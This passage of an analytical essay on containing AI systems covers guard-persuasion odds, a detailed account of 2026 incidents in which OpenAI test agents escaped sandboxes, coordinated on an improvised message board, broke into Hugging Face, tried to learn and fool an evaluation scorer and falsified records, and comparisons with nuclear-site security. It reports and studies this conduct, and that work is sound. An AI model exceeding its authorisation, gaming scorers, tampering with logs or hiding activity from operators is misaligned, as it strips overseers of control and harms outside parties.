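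When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading offers little protection, because a guard could release the AI long before regretting the decision.

### A thousand conversations

An AI system could make up for a low success rate by trying many times to persuade its guards to let it out. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.1%, since nobody has measured the real figure. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

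If a release needs the agreement of two people, and the system has to persuade each of them separately, it persuades both in one encounter out of a million, provided their decisions are independent. The chance of a release over 1,000 encounters then falls to about 0.1%, which is less than 1/600 of the chance with one person.

Most of that gain depends on independence. What matters is how likely the second person is to agree once the first has done so:

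| Chance that the second person agrees once the first has | Chance of a release in 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 100% | 63% |

Two guards on the same shift are unlikely to make independent decisions. They read the same messages, so an argument that persuades one is more likely to persuade the other. They may also be equally tired, or under pressure from the same manager. Once the system has persuaded the first guard, it has a human ally whom the second guard knows and trusts, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the strangers in their study may have been less persuasive than friends would be. The AI-box games don't test any of this, because the standard rules allow only one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky suggested versions with a committee but left it to others to play them.

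Operators could protect the second person's independence by not showing them the system's messages. The second person would see the request and the results of outside tests, and decide before talking to the first. Secure sites that pair staff to guard against human insiders have much the same problem, since colleagues can also persuade each other.

The 63% figure also assumes that each encounter has an independent chance of success. Suppose instead that one person in 1,000 would always give in and everyone else never would. A system that meets 1,000 different guards still has a 63% chance of finding such a person, but one that meets the same ten guards 100 times each has only about a 1% chance. Repetition had little effect in the American trial, which fits the second assumption slightly better and suggests using a small, carefully chosen staff. But a system that remembers its failures could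 improve with practice, so operators would also have reason to clear its memory between conversations.

The system can keep trying only until someone stops it. If guards recognise and report one failed attempt in ten, and the operators then shut the system down for good, its chance of ever persuading a single guard falls from 63% to about 1%. If they report one in a hundred, the chance falls to about 9%.

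## AI agents that left their test environments in 2026

Catching a failed attempt early helps only if the operators recognise it and act on it. OpenAI staff had several chances to do this in the summer of 2026, when agents the company was training and testing escaped their sandboxes, exchanged messages without permission and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26 with a longer technical report, described the episode as a "warning shot".

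### What the agents did and what staff knew

OpenAI trains and tests its agents on tasks in sandboxes. Many of these sandboxes had no internet access, and agents on different tasks were supposed to work alone. To let agents install software, however, the sandboxes kept a link to a service inside OpenAI's network, and that service could reach the internet. The technical report from OpenAI gives this sequence of events:

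| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What staff knew or decided |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Began leaving notes for one another, then reached the internet | Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator-level control of the shared service | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop it |
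| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service until it failed | After another alert, responders found the takeover and took the service offline |
| July 6–7 | Tried to get back online and failed | Staff brought a rebuilt service online, which erased the notes, and resumed the tests |
| July 8–13 | Got back online, built a new message board and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face | Staff did not detect the break-in |
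| July 19 | Took administrator-level control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | An alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37 |
| July 20–21 | | Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in, then disclosed it |

The incidents began on May 8, when an agent in training received a spreadsheet exercise that depended on online files it could not open. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible, but the agent kept looking for a workaround and tried unsuccessfully to get online. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, creating an improvised message board.

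Staff noticed something wrong about six weeks, two weeks and six days before the Hugging Face break-in began. In June the responders understood most of what was happening, because they had traced the alert to the test and to the message board. But the leaders who handled the July 5 incident still didn't know about the board or understand what it meant that agents were talking to each other. At least two groups of people at OpenAI had seen the board before those in charge understood it.

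Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others. In its technical report, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post the same day it said they "should have".

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered an intrusion. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI first found evidence on July 20 that its own agents might be responsible.

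The response on July 19 was also slow compared with how fast the agents worked. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and created an administrator account for themselves. OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials to interfere with the monitoring, but the credentials could have helped an agent hide from it.

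### What outside investigators found

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the agents' written reasoning.

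OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents when it resumed its tests in July. According to METR, about 1,200 of them used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that block cyberattacks in the public version.

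One agent started the board on the evening of July 8, after concluding that its task was impossible and that other agents might have ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. Some agents began coordinating the others. One of these coordinators sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients divided many of them among further agents.

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to retrieve hidden data from a program by using one specified weakness. Some of the tasks can't be solved that way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

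Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the hidden data without attacking the program. But they had read the published description of the test and believed an automated scorer would check how they got the answer and fail anyone who had cheated. They therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues.

METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and this interest seems to have been the main motive for about 60. About 30 seem to have been looking mainly for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's version of the test checked only the answer and did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so they could have passed by submitting what they already had.

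The agents therefore attacked for petty reasons. They did not need a wish to escape or a grievance against people to do real damage. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An operator who asks only whether a system has some reason to break free may overlook much more ordinary reasons for leaving its test environment.

Many of the agents also knew that they were doing something their operators had not authorised. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents using the board before the attack joined in. A few refused. When an agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the first dropped the idea. In all the records, between three and six agents considered telling a human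 what was going on, and none did. Some thought it was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it.

METR's agent counts look reliable. It picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, and concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The findings on motive are weaker. The records were too long for people to read in the time available, so METR left much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a while to notice, and METR did not have time to check the classification of motives closely. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR says it can't rule out that the model misled it.

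The agents had also falsified entries in about 7% of the records used as evidence, although all the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR could not question the main model, which OpenAI had locked away.

The inquiry also had limits that OpenAI helped to set. OpenAI chose the dates, which left out both the first weeks in May and the takeover of its own systems on July 19. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one added at OpenAI's request. The inquiry did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text, though METR judged that the report disclosed any removals important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators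 in influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

### Why the safeguards were missing

OpenAI ran ExploitGym to find out the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using them for cyberattacks. The agents also worked without the standing instructions that OpenAI's products give a model and without the second model that reviews risky actions. Some of the company's most capable agents were therefore attempting its most dangerous tasks under weaker safeguards than those applied to paying customers. A test with every safeguard on measures the safeguards as well as the model, but removing them meant that containment depended almost entirely on the sandbox.

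OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. They covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its later monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

A day's earlier warning would have been valuable, because the agents went from running commands on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. But the estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning about this incident, and monitors tend to do well on events their makers have studied. An earlier alert would also have helped only if it reached someone who would act on it. Staff received an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and let the test continue.

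The sandbox itself had passed OpenAI's checks, but the shared service it depended on contained flaws that neither OpenAI nor the service's developer had known about. Because many sandboxes depended on the service, agents could use it to reach each other as well as the internet. OpenAI had treated blocking internet access and blocking contact between agents as separate restrictions, but flaws in the one service defeated both. In early July, staff repaired the flaws they had found but kept the shared service, and within two days of the rebuild the agents had found another way through. After the alert on July 19, OpenAI removed the service from its research sandboxes.

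OpenAI reviewed the training runs behind the internal research model and found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often as training went on. In some cases they had earned rewards for solving a task this way, which would have strengthened the habit. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board existed. Erasing the board on July 6 removed the messages, but not whatever the model had already learned from using it.

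OpenAI later tested how much the safeguards it already used in its products would have helped. Giving a model ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. This would not necessarily have prevented the incident, since a hundredth of the 700 attackers is still seven, and it took only one agent to start the message board. But most agents joined an attack that others had already begun, so a smaller group might never have drawn in others.

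### New rules, and a second escape in September

After the incident, OpenAI made its reasoning monitors compulsory for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being called that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on June 27 staff had looked for a reason to stop the test and had not found one.

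OpenAI also set out to clarify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. In late August it was still building tools to let responders halt every evaluation of a given type across the company, and a mechanism to end an evaluation if nobody answered an alert. So in July OpenAI had no single switch to stop its own tests. Its responders began stopping the runs on the afternoon of July 19 and had fully blocked new ones by the following day.

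A real incident soon tested the new arrangements. On September 20, an agent in training was searching for information in a sandbox that should have given it only an offline copy of the web. It reached the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timings from OpenAI's report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. Somebody at OpenAI shut it down manually roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

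According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI had argued beforehand that the training run was safe because the agent could not reach the live internet and, if it did, "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". The agent did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it, but the automatic stop that should have followed failed.

Detection was much faster in September than in July. In July the agents had been back online for more than eleven days before an alert exposed them, while in September the alert came after 12 minutes. The time taken to stop the agents after the alert improved much less, from about five and a half hours to two and a half, even though the September case was far simpler, with one agent instead of hundreds. Two and a half hours is five times the limit that OpenAI had announced less than a month earlier for the most severe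 alerts. The technical report's example of such an alert is a breach of a critical security boundary, and the September case appears to have been such a breach.

The harm seems to have been slight. The agent asked a chatbot questions, which is much less serious than breaking into a company, and it was still doing its assigned search. The failed attempt to stop the agent is more worrying than anything it did, because the attempt would have failed in the same way against an agent with worse intentions.

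OpenAI responded to both incidents by halting work. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the first pause began in late July and lasted two weeks. It covered reinforcement learning on the newest models intended for release, and the company moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The second pause, announced on September 25, covered all training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI also abandoned training of the model that had escaped.

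OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). These pauses were expensive, so they count against the fear that a company would never use its kill switch. They are weaker evidence that it would do so in time, because the first came after the break-in and the second came five days after the escape that prompted it.

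OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a smaller, more encouraging case from the same summer. The company gave a limited number of its staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and the model failed in new ways that the tests before release had not caught. OpenAI withdrew access, used what it had learned to build new tests and closer monitoring, and then restored limited access. The containment argument assumes that operators will respond this way, which was easier here because few people were using the model and no customers were waiting for it.

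### Other incidents

After searching its records, OpenAI had by late September acknowledged dozens of other incidents in which agents under test took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Kahn. Some involved government websites in the United States and Australia, and in some the agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Apart from the September 20 escape, all the activity OpenAI had reported dated from July 20 or earlier.

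Several of the American cases were minor. Condon describes agents that went beyond OpenAI's instructions while searching federal websites. One group found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being told to. Both the commission and the Department of Education said they had found no sign of harm, and OpenAI's account mentions no disclosure of secret information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

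The problem is not limited to OpenAI's sandbox. Axios reports that, in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. METR notes that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards. OpenAI has published by far the most detail about its own failures, which makes it look worse than companies that have published less.

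The late discoveries give some reason to doubt that operators will notice trouble in time. OpenAI found most of these incidents because one very large break-in prompted it to look back for others. The number of known escapes therefore depends partly on how hard each company has searched, and the true number is probably higher.

### Whether any agent resisted being stopped

An agent that leaves its sandbox is rebelling only if it also works against its operators' attempts to stop it. Neither OpenAI nor METR describes an agent acting to prevent its own shutdown. This is useful but not strong evidence that none did, because METR was not asked to look for such behaviour and its study period ended on July 13, six days before OpenAI began stopping the runs. METR therefore did not examine the time when resistance would have been most likely.

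METR's observations are evidence against a drive to survive, because an agent that valued its own continued running above all else would be very unlikely to agree to the risks that some of these agents accepted. To learn how the scorer worked, the agents needed volunteers for experiments that could ruin a volunteer's own task or crash it permanently, and a number of them agreed. Other agents recruited the volunteers, sometimes with considerable pressure, and favoured those that had little working time left or had spoiled their own chances of passing. One agent received permission to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to run the experiment. Another had doubts about giving up its remaining time but concluded that keeping its promise would help many others.

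These agents behaved very differently from the models in some of the shutdown experiments, which interfered with a switch so they could finish a few maths problems. Both may still have been pursuing a score. In the ExploitGym runs, the goal had widened from one agent's score to the group's, and many agents did work that could only benefit others.

The agent that had started the message board met another agent with the same task and far more time left. It handed over its notes, and the second agent went on to direct much of the group's work. A motive that belongs to a task should end when the task ends, but here other agents carried it on. A group like this could continue after any one member was shut down, even if no agent resisted. Theories of the off switch mostly leave out this problem because they cover only a single machine with a single switch.

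Operators who want to stop such a group also have to deal with whatever it leaves behind. Early on July 20, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. The day before, agents running on a different internal model had found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator-level control. OpenAI does not suggest that the earlier agents left it there for their successors.

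The agents worked against some of their operators' controls. They often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face, and at least a fifth of those METR studied were interested in altering the records of their own actions. In nearly all cases, though, they were trying to fool the scorer or remove an immediate obstacle. METR found very little reasoning about hiding from people, and the clearest examples concerned Hugging Face. When Hugging Face cut off their access, some agents told the others that the route was closed or decided to wait.

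The return to the internet on July 8 is harder to classify, because agents found a new way out soon after staff had closed another. They seem to have rediscovered the idea for themselves, perhaps with help from training, rather than to have been defying the staff. They were newly launched agents on a rebuilt service, and the one that set up the main message board did not know about an earlier board that other agents had started only hours before. The summer's events included sustained action that many of the agents knew their operators had not authorised, but little sign that agents resisted being shut down.

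### How hard a test of containment this was

The incidents did not test strict containment. OpenAI's sandboxes were software boundaries with a permitted link to the outside, and tens of thousands of agents worked inside them with safeguards deliberately turned down. That falls short of the security standard of a nuclear site. The incidents show that agents can escape this kind of containment, as most engineers would have expected, but they don't show what would happen behind an air gap.

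The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it weakens the argument. OpenAI kept the link because agents that can't install software are of little use, which is the old trade-off between confinement and usefulness. After the worst incident in its history, it tightened its sandboxes under public scrutiny, and an agent got out again within about two months. If a wealthy and well-informed company uses containment at this level, stricter containment is reassuring only to the extent that companies adopt it.

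The other defence is that the operators regained control. OpenAI stopped the agents, rebuilt the systems they had taken over, and restricted access to the internal model. OpenAI does not report that any agent copied a model's weights to an outside machine, so every agent depended on hardware that the company controlled. Cutting the power is enough to stop agents as long as they depend on such hardware.

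However, OpenAI's switch did not end the attack on Hugging Face, the worst incident so far. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. METR does not know why, but thinks it more likely that an outside process ended their runs than that they all ran out of time at once. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13, and OpenAI did not notice the attack until July 19.

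In May 2026, two months before the break-in, METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report* that AI agents inside the leading companies could plausibly start small rogue deployments, but could not make them highly robust against shutdown. The July break-in fits the conclusion about shutdown well, because the agents' activity collapsed once people acted to stop it. But METR may have underestimated how large such deployments could be. OpenAI had started these agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the full sense, but hundreds of them pursued a joint project for days without their operators knowing.

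Whether a shutdown works also depends on how well the operators know what they are running. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using the internal model and its close relatives was shut down. On July 29 they found another version from the same family, with little traffic, still available on OpenAI's own systems, and shut that down too. Staff had missed it for six days while the whole company was looking. It had not been hiding, and nothing suggests that it did any harm.

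## The safety record of nuclear and military sites

The practices used to guard nuclear plants and military bases have decades of experience behind them. Their safety record is good, but not as good as people tend to assume when they argue that an AI guarded the same way could not rebel, and some of the reasons for that record do not apply to AI. Nuclear sites have a basic duty to know exactly what they hold and where it is, which OpenAI did not manage with its own models in July.

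### What the standard consists of

The basic principle is defence in depth, which means placing several barriers between a hazard and the public. In a typical reactor, sealed metal tubes hold the fuel, a thick steel vessel surrounds the core, and a concrete building surrounds the vessel. Operators also plan for all three to fail, for example by preparing to evacuate the area.

The shutdown system works separately from the controls that run the plant day to day. In the most common type of reactor, electromagnets hold rods above the core, and cutting the current lets the rods drop in and stop the chain reaction. A power failure therefore stops the reactor instead of disabling the switch. Nitzberg's chip works similarly, running only while it keeps receiving permission. If the rods stick, operators can stop the reaction by injecting a liquid that contains boron.

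Other rules deal with people. At American nuclear weapons sites, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each member of a pair must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Employers check people's backgrounds before giving them access and keep watching afterwards for signs of trouble, such as heavy drinking or debt. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American civil reactors, stations its own inspectors at every plant and can order a plant to close. At least once every three years, the guards at each plant also practise defending its vital equipment against a team of mock attackers.

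### The good record

Commercial reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, a reactor-year being one reactor operating for one year. Power plants have had three major accidents in that time: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one per 6,700 reactor-years, or roughly one every 16 years for a world with a little over 400 reactors. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, so counting reactors instead of accidents gives one per 4,000 reactor-years. These rates are about 1.5 and 2.5 times the NRC's benchmark for damage to a reactor core, which is one per 10,000 reactor-years.

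Unplanned shutdowns have also become much rarer. According to industry figures, a typical American reactor had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. No nuclear weapons accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion, but there have been close calls, and the US Defense Department lists 32 serious accidents between 1950 and 1980.

A dozen AI sites with the reactors' rate of major accidents would have, on average, about one among them every 550 years. If that rate carried over to AI, it would be a strong argument for the nuclear standard.

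The nuclear safety record might not carry over to AI, partly because reactor staff get more practice at shutting down. Most reactors have to shut down for refuelling, usually every year or two, and staff test the shutdown equipment in between, so they tend to find faults when nothing depends on it. An AI company rarely has an ordinary reason to stop everything. An agent was already online when OpenAI found out that its automatic stop did not work.

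### What went wrong when safeguards failed

Inquiries into failures can't show how common failures are, but they are the best evidence of how a well-guarded site goes wrong.

On February 25, 1983, operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey were starting up a reactor when low water in a steam generator set off an automatic shutdown signal. The reactor kept running because the two circuit breakers that the signal should have opened had both stuck. Opening either one would have dropped the control rods. An operator shut the reactor down by hand about 30 seconds later, which worked because the manual switch also triggered a second mechanism in the same breakers.

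When staff reviewed the records, they found that the automatic shutdown had also failed on February 22. Nobody had noticed because an operator happened to use the manual switch at almost the same moment. The NRC blamed poor maintenance, fined the company $850,000, and told plants that after every unplanned shutdown they must determine whether the shutdown equipment had worked before restarting the reactor. A successful shutdown can hide a broken switch, and two breakers with the same neglected part offer far less protection than two independent ones.

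When an earthquake struck on March 11, 2011, the three reactors running at Fukushima shut down automatically. But the radioactive material in a core gives off 6% to 7% of the reactor's full heat just after shutdown, and still around half a percent a day later, so pumps have to keep cooling it. About 50 minutes after the earthquake, a tsunami flooded the site and knocked out nearly all of its emergency generators. Without cooling, all three cores melted, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. In 2012, the Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry called it "a profoundly manmade disaster" because the company and its regulators had known about the tsunami risk and done too little. The regulators were too close to the company to prevent the disaster. Stopping the process that causes a danger does not always end the danger. An AI system could likewise leave behind altered software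 or people still acting on its instructions after it is switched off.

On August 29, 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded a B-52 bomber with twelve cruise missiles that should all have carried dummy warheads, but six carried nuclear ones. The aircraft stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require and flew to Louisiana the next day, where a ground crew eventually noticed the nuclear warheads. For about 36 hours, nobody knew that they were missing. The storage crew and the loading crew should have caught the mistake but did not, and a member of the aircrew inspected only the missiles on one wing, which had dummies. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2008 that attention to the nuclear mission had declined since the end of the Cold War. People had probably come to see each check as unnecessary because there were so many others.

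At the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which stores much of America's highly enriched uranium, people discounted the alarms during an intrusion in 2012. Early on July 28, three peace protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got past the fences to the outer wall of the uranium store, painted slogans on it and hit it with hammers. The Energy Department's Inspector General reported a month later that a camera covering the area had been broken for about six months, that guards were used to false alarms, and that officers who heard the hammering put it down to maintenance. The report described "troubling displays of ineptitude". Federal officials at the site knew that repairs were overdue but believed their arrangement with the contractor barred them from intervening. The protesters never got inside the building, but they had not really tested that last barrier. OpenAI's staff explained away an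 alert in June 2026 much as the guards at Y-12 had.

Two other cases concern isolated computers. In 2008, hostile software got into American military networks, including classified ones. William Lynn, the deputy defence secretary, later called it "the most significant breach of U.S. military computers ever", and the clean-up took more than a year. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had sabotaged machines at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, although the plant's control systems had no internet connection. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges. An air gap can therefore fail, but in both cases skilled outsiders were trying to get in, with a foreign government reportedly behind them. An AI system trying to get out would not necessarily have such help.

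### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

Sociologists have long disagreed about how to interpret such failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will produce serious accidents however well people run them. His main example was Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling.

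Perrow held that this kind of accident comes from a combination of interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that small faults can combine in ways that nobody foresaw and that operators can't understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to stop and think. Complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, but tight coupling requires strict central rules, so an organisation that needs both will do at least one of them badly.

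In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and their colleagues at Berkeley studied organisations that had far fewer accidents than the danger of their work would suggest, among them aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These organisations put safety ahead of output, trained constantly, kept people and equipment in reserve, and let junior staff make urgent decisions. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can stop a landing. In one case, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where it could have wrecked an engine. The ship diverted its aircraft until someone found the tool, and the next day the officers commended the sailor at a ceremony.

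The political scientist Scott Sagan (1993), in *The Limits of Safety*, tested both theories on the American nuclear arsenal, which should have been a good case for the Berkeley school. He found many more near-accidents than he had expected. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder, shot at it, and set off a sabotage alarm that sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, and it sounded the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

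In that case, a security measure caused the danger. Sagan later argued that adding guards can make a site less safe, because the new guards may share a weakness with the old ones, everyone may rely on somebody else to act, and managers who feel protected may take more risks. He also doubted that organisations learn as readily as the Berkeley school implied, since people who expect punishment tend to hide their mistakes.

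La Porte replied in 1994 that critics had attacked a straw man, because he and his colleagues had never claimed that any set of practices could guarantee safety. They had only described how some organisations achieved a very good record. If so, both schools can be right. Good practice makes accidents rare, as the figures for reactors suggest, but they can still happen in a system with many safeguards.

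The more optimistic school offers little reassurance about AI companies. The organisations La Porte and Rochlin admired understood their technology thoroughly and did not learn by trial and error where an error could be disastrous. AI companies release new models every few months, find out what the models can do by testing them, and compete on speed. Perrow's conditions fit them better. At OpenAI, agents used a software installation service as a meeting place, an interaction nobody had planned for, and they acted much faster than the staff.

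### How far the analogy holds

A reactor cannot plan, so it cannot wait for a night when the guards are short-staffed or behave differently during a test. Its faults have physical causes, so engineers can measure how often a pump or a breaker fails and expect roughly the same rate next year. Reactor operators also get direct help from physics that operators of an AI system lack. In most designs, the chain reaction slows when the core overheats, and gravity pulls the control rods down.

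Nuclear material is much easier to account for than model weights. If someone removes a kilogram of uranium, inspectors can detect the loss by weighing what is left. Copying a model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal that a copy was made. Uranium is also difficult to replace, whereas anyone with one copy of the weights can make a thousand more.

The third difference is that an AI system's advice is useful only if somebody acts on it, whereas people can use a nuclear plant's electricity without having to believe anything. The electricity works the same whatever the state of the reactor.

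AI is in some ways easier to keep safe than a nuclear reactor. A data centre that loses power does not need days of cooling to protect the surrounding district. Engineers can also save a model, run it again under the same conditions, and try out a dangerous situation thousands of times in a simulation, which they cannot do with a meltdown.

The closer comparison is with a hostile employee. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, Matthew Bunn and Sagan (2014) noted that the known thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material have generally involved insiders. They warned managers against assuming that background checks had solved the insider problem, or that disloyalty happens only in other organisations. Insiders can also be hard to find. In August 2014, somebody with access to the Doel nuclear plant in Belgium deliberately wrecked a reactor's turbine, causing damage that probably exceeded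 $100 million. The reactor shut down safely, but investigators never publicly identified the culprit.

An AI system that works inside a company already has legitimate access, knows some of the procedures, and may be useful enough that colleagues forgive small irregularities. Several of the usual protections against insiders don't apply to it. It has no past employers to ask and no fear of prison. The two-person rule works because two people seldom want to commit the same crime, but two copies of one model are likely to make the same judgement, so using one copy to check another may add no protection. However, operators can record everything an AI system writes, including its reasoning, and erase its memory every evening, which no employer could do to a human suspect.

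### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the nearest thing AI companies have to a nuclear security standard. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five levels of protection by the attackers each should defeat.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Independent security layers required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No number given |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | No number given |
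| 3 | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees | 2 |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 4 |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 |

Level 2 consists mostly of standard good practice, applied everywhere. At level 3 the company restricts who can reach the weights and assumes that an attacker may already be inside. At level 4 it builds the most important limits into hardware instead of trusting ordinary software to enforce them. At level 5 it keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, at a site where everyone works under supervision, and protects them as strongly as the most secret government information. RAND made an exception for copies that serve customers, because an isolated copy can't answer anyone over the internet.

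The experts largely agreed about the first two levels but much less about the last two. Some thought the measures for level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. In 2024, RAND concluded that level 5 was "currently not possible". Level 5's requirement of eight independent layers may be the hardest to meet, because the layers have to be independent in practice, as Salem showed with two.

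RAND limited the study behind these levels to the risk that someone steals, copies or imitates a model's weights, so a high rating does not measure containment. Some security measures serve both purposes because they restrict the model as well as a thief. One of the measures for level 4 is a hardware cap on how much data can leave the place where the weights are, which applies Lampson's old idea of limiting a channel's capacity. If a model takes up two terabytes and the cap is 100 kilobytes a second (both figures are illustrative), copying it out would take about 230 days, whether a spy or the model itself was doing the copying.

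The same cap would do little against an agent that doesn't need to copy itself. A hundred kilobytes holds about 15,000 words, which is more than enough to send commands or argue with a guard. As far as anyone knows, the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. A company could probably meet the requirements for guarding weights at the middle levels while still giving its agents a way to reach the internet.

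Security specialists have begun to fill this gap. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed rules for level 5, written with advice from security staff at several AI companies. The draft counts an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out as "a distinct form of insider threat". It leaves measures aimed specifically at such a model to later versions, on the grounds that defences against foreign states provide much of the same protection. That is partly true. The draft requires an air gap, pairs of vetted staff in the most sensitive areas, and confined environments for any experiments that AI models run. Together these would block most of what happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, but they would not help staff judge whether to believe what the model writes.

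Experts seem to see the gap too. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research which projects would bring the most security for the money. Studying how an AI system might attack the infrastructure that runs it came fifth. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, and RAND had independent reviewers check it for that reason.

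### Where the companies stand

In *Security*, a talk given in May 2025, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, though some were well below that and a few were perhaps starting on parts of level 4. This was a personal estimate, since companies do not publish their ratings.

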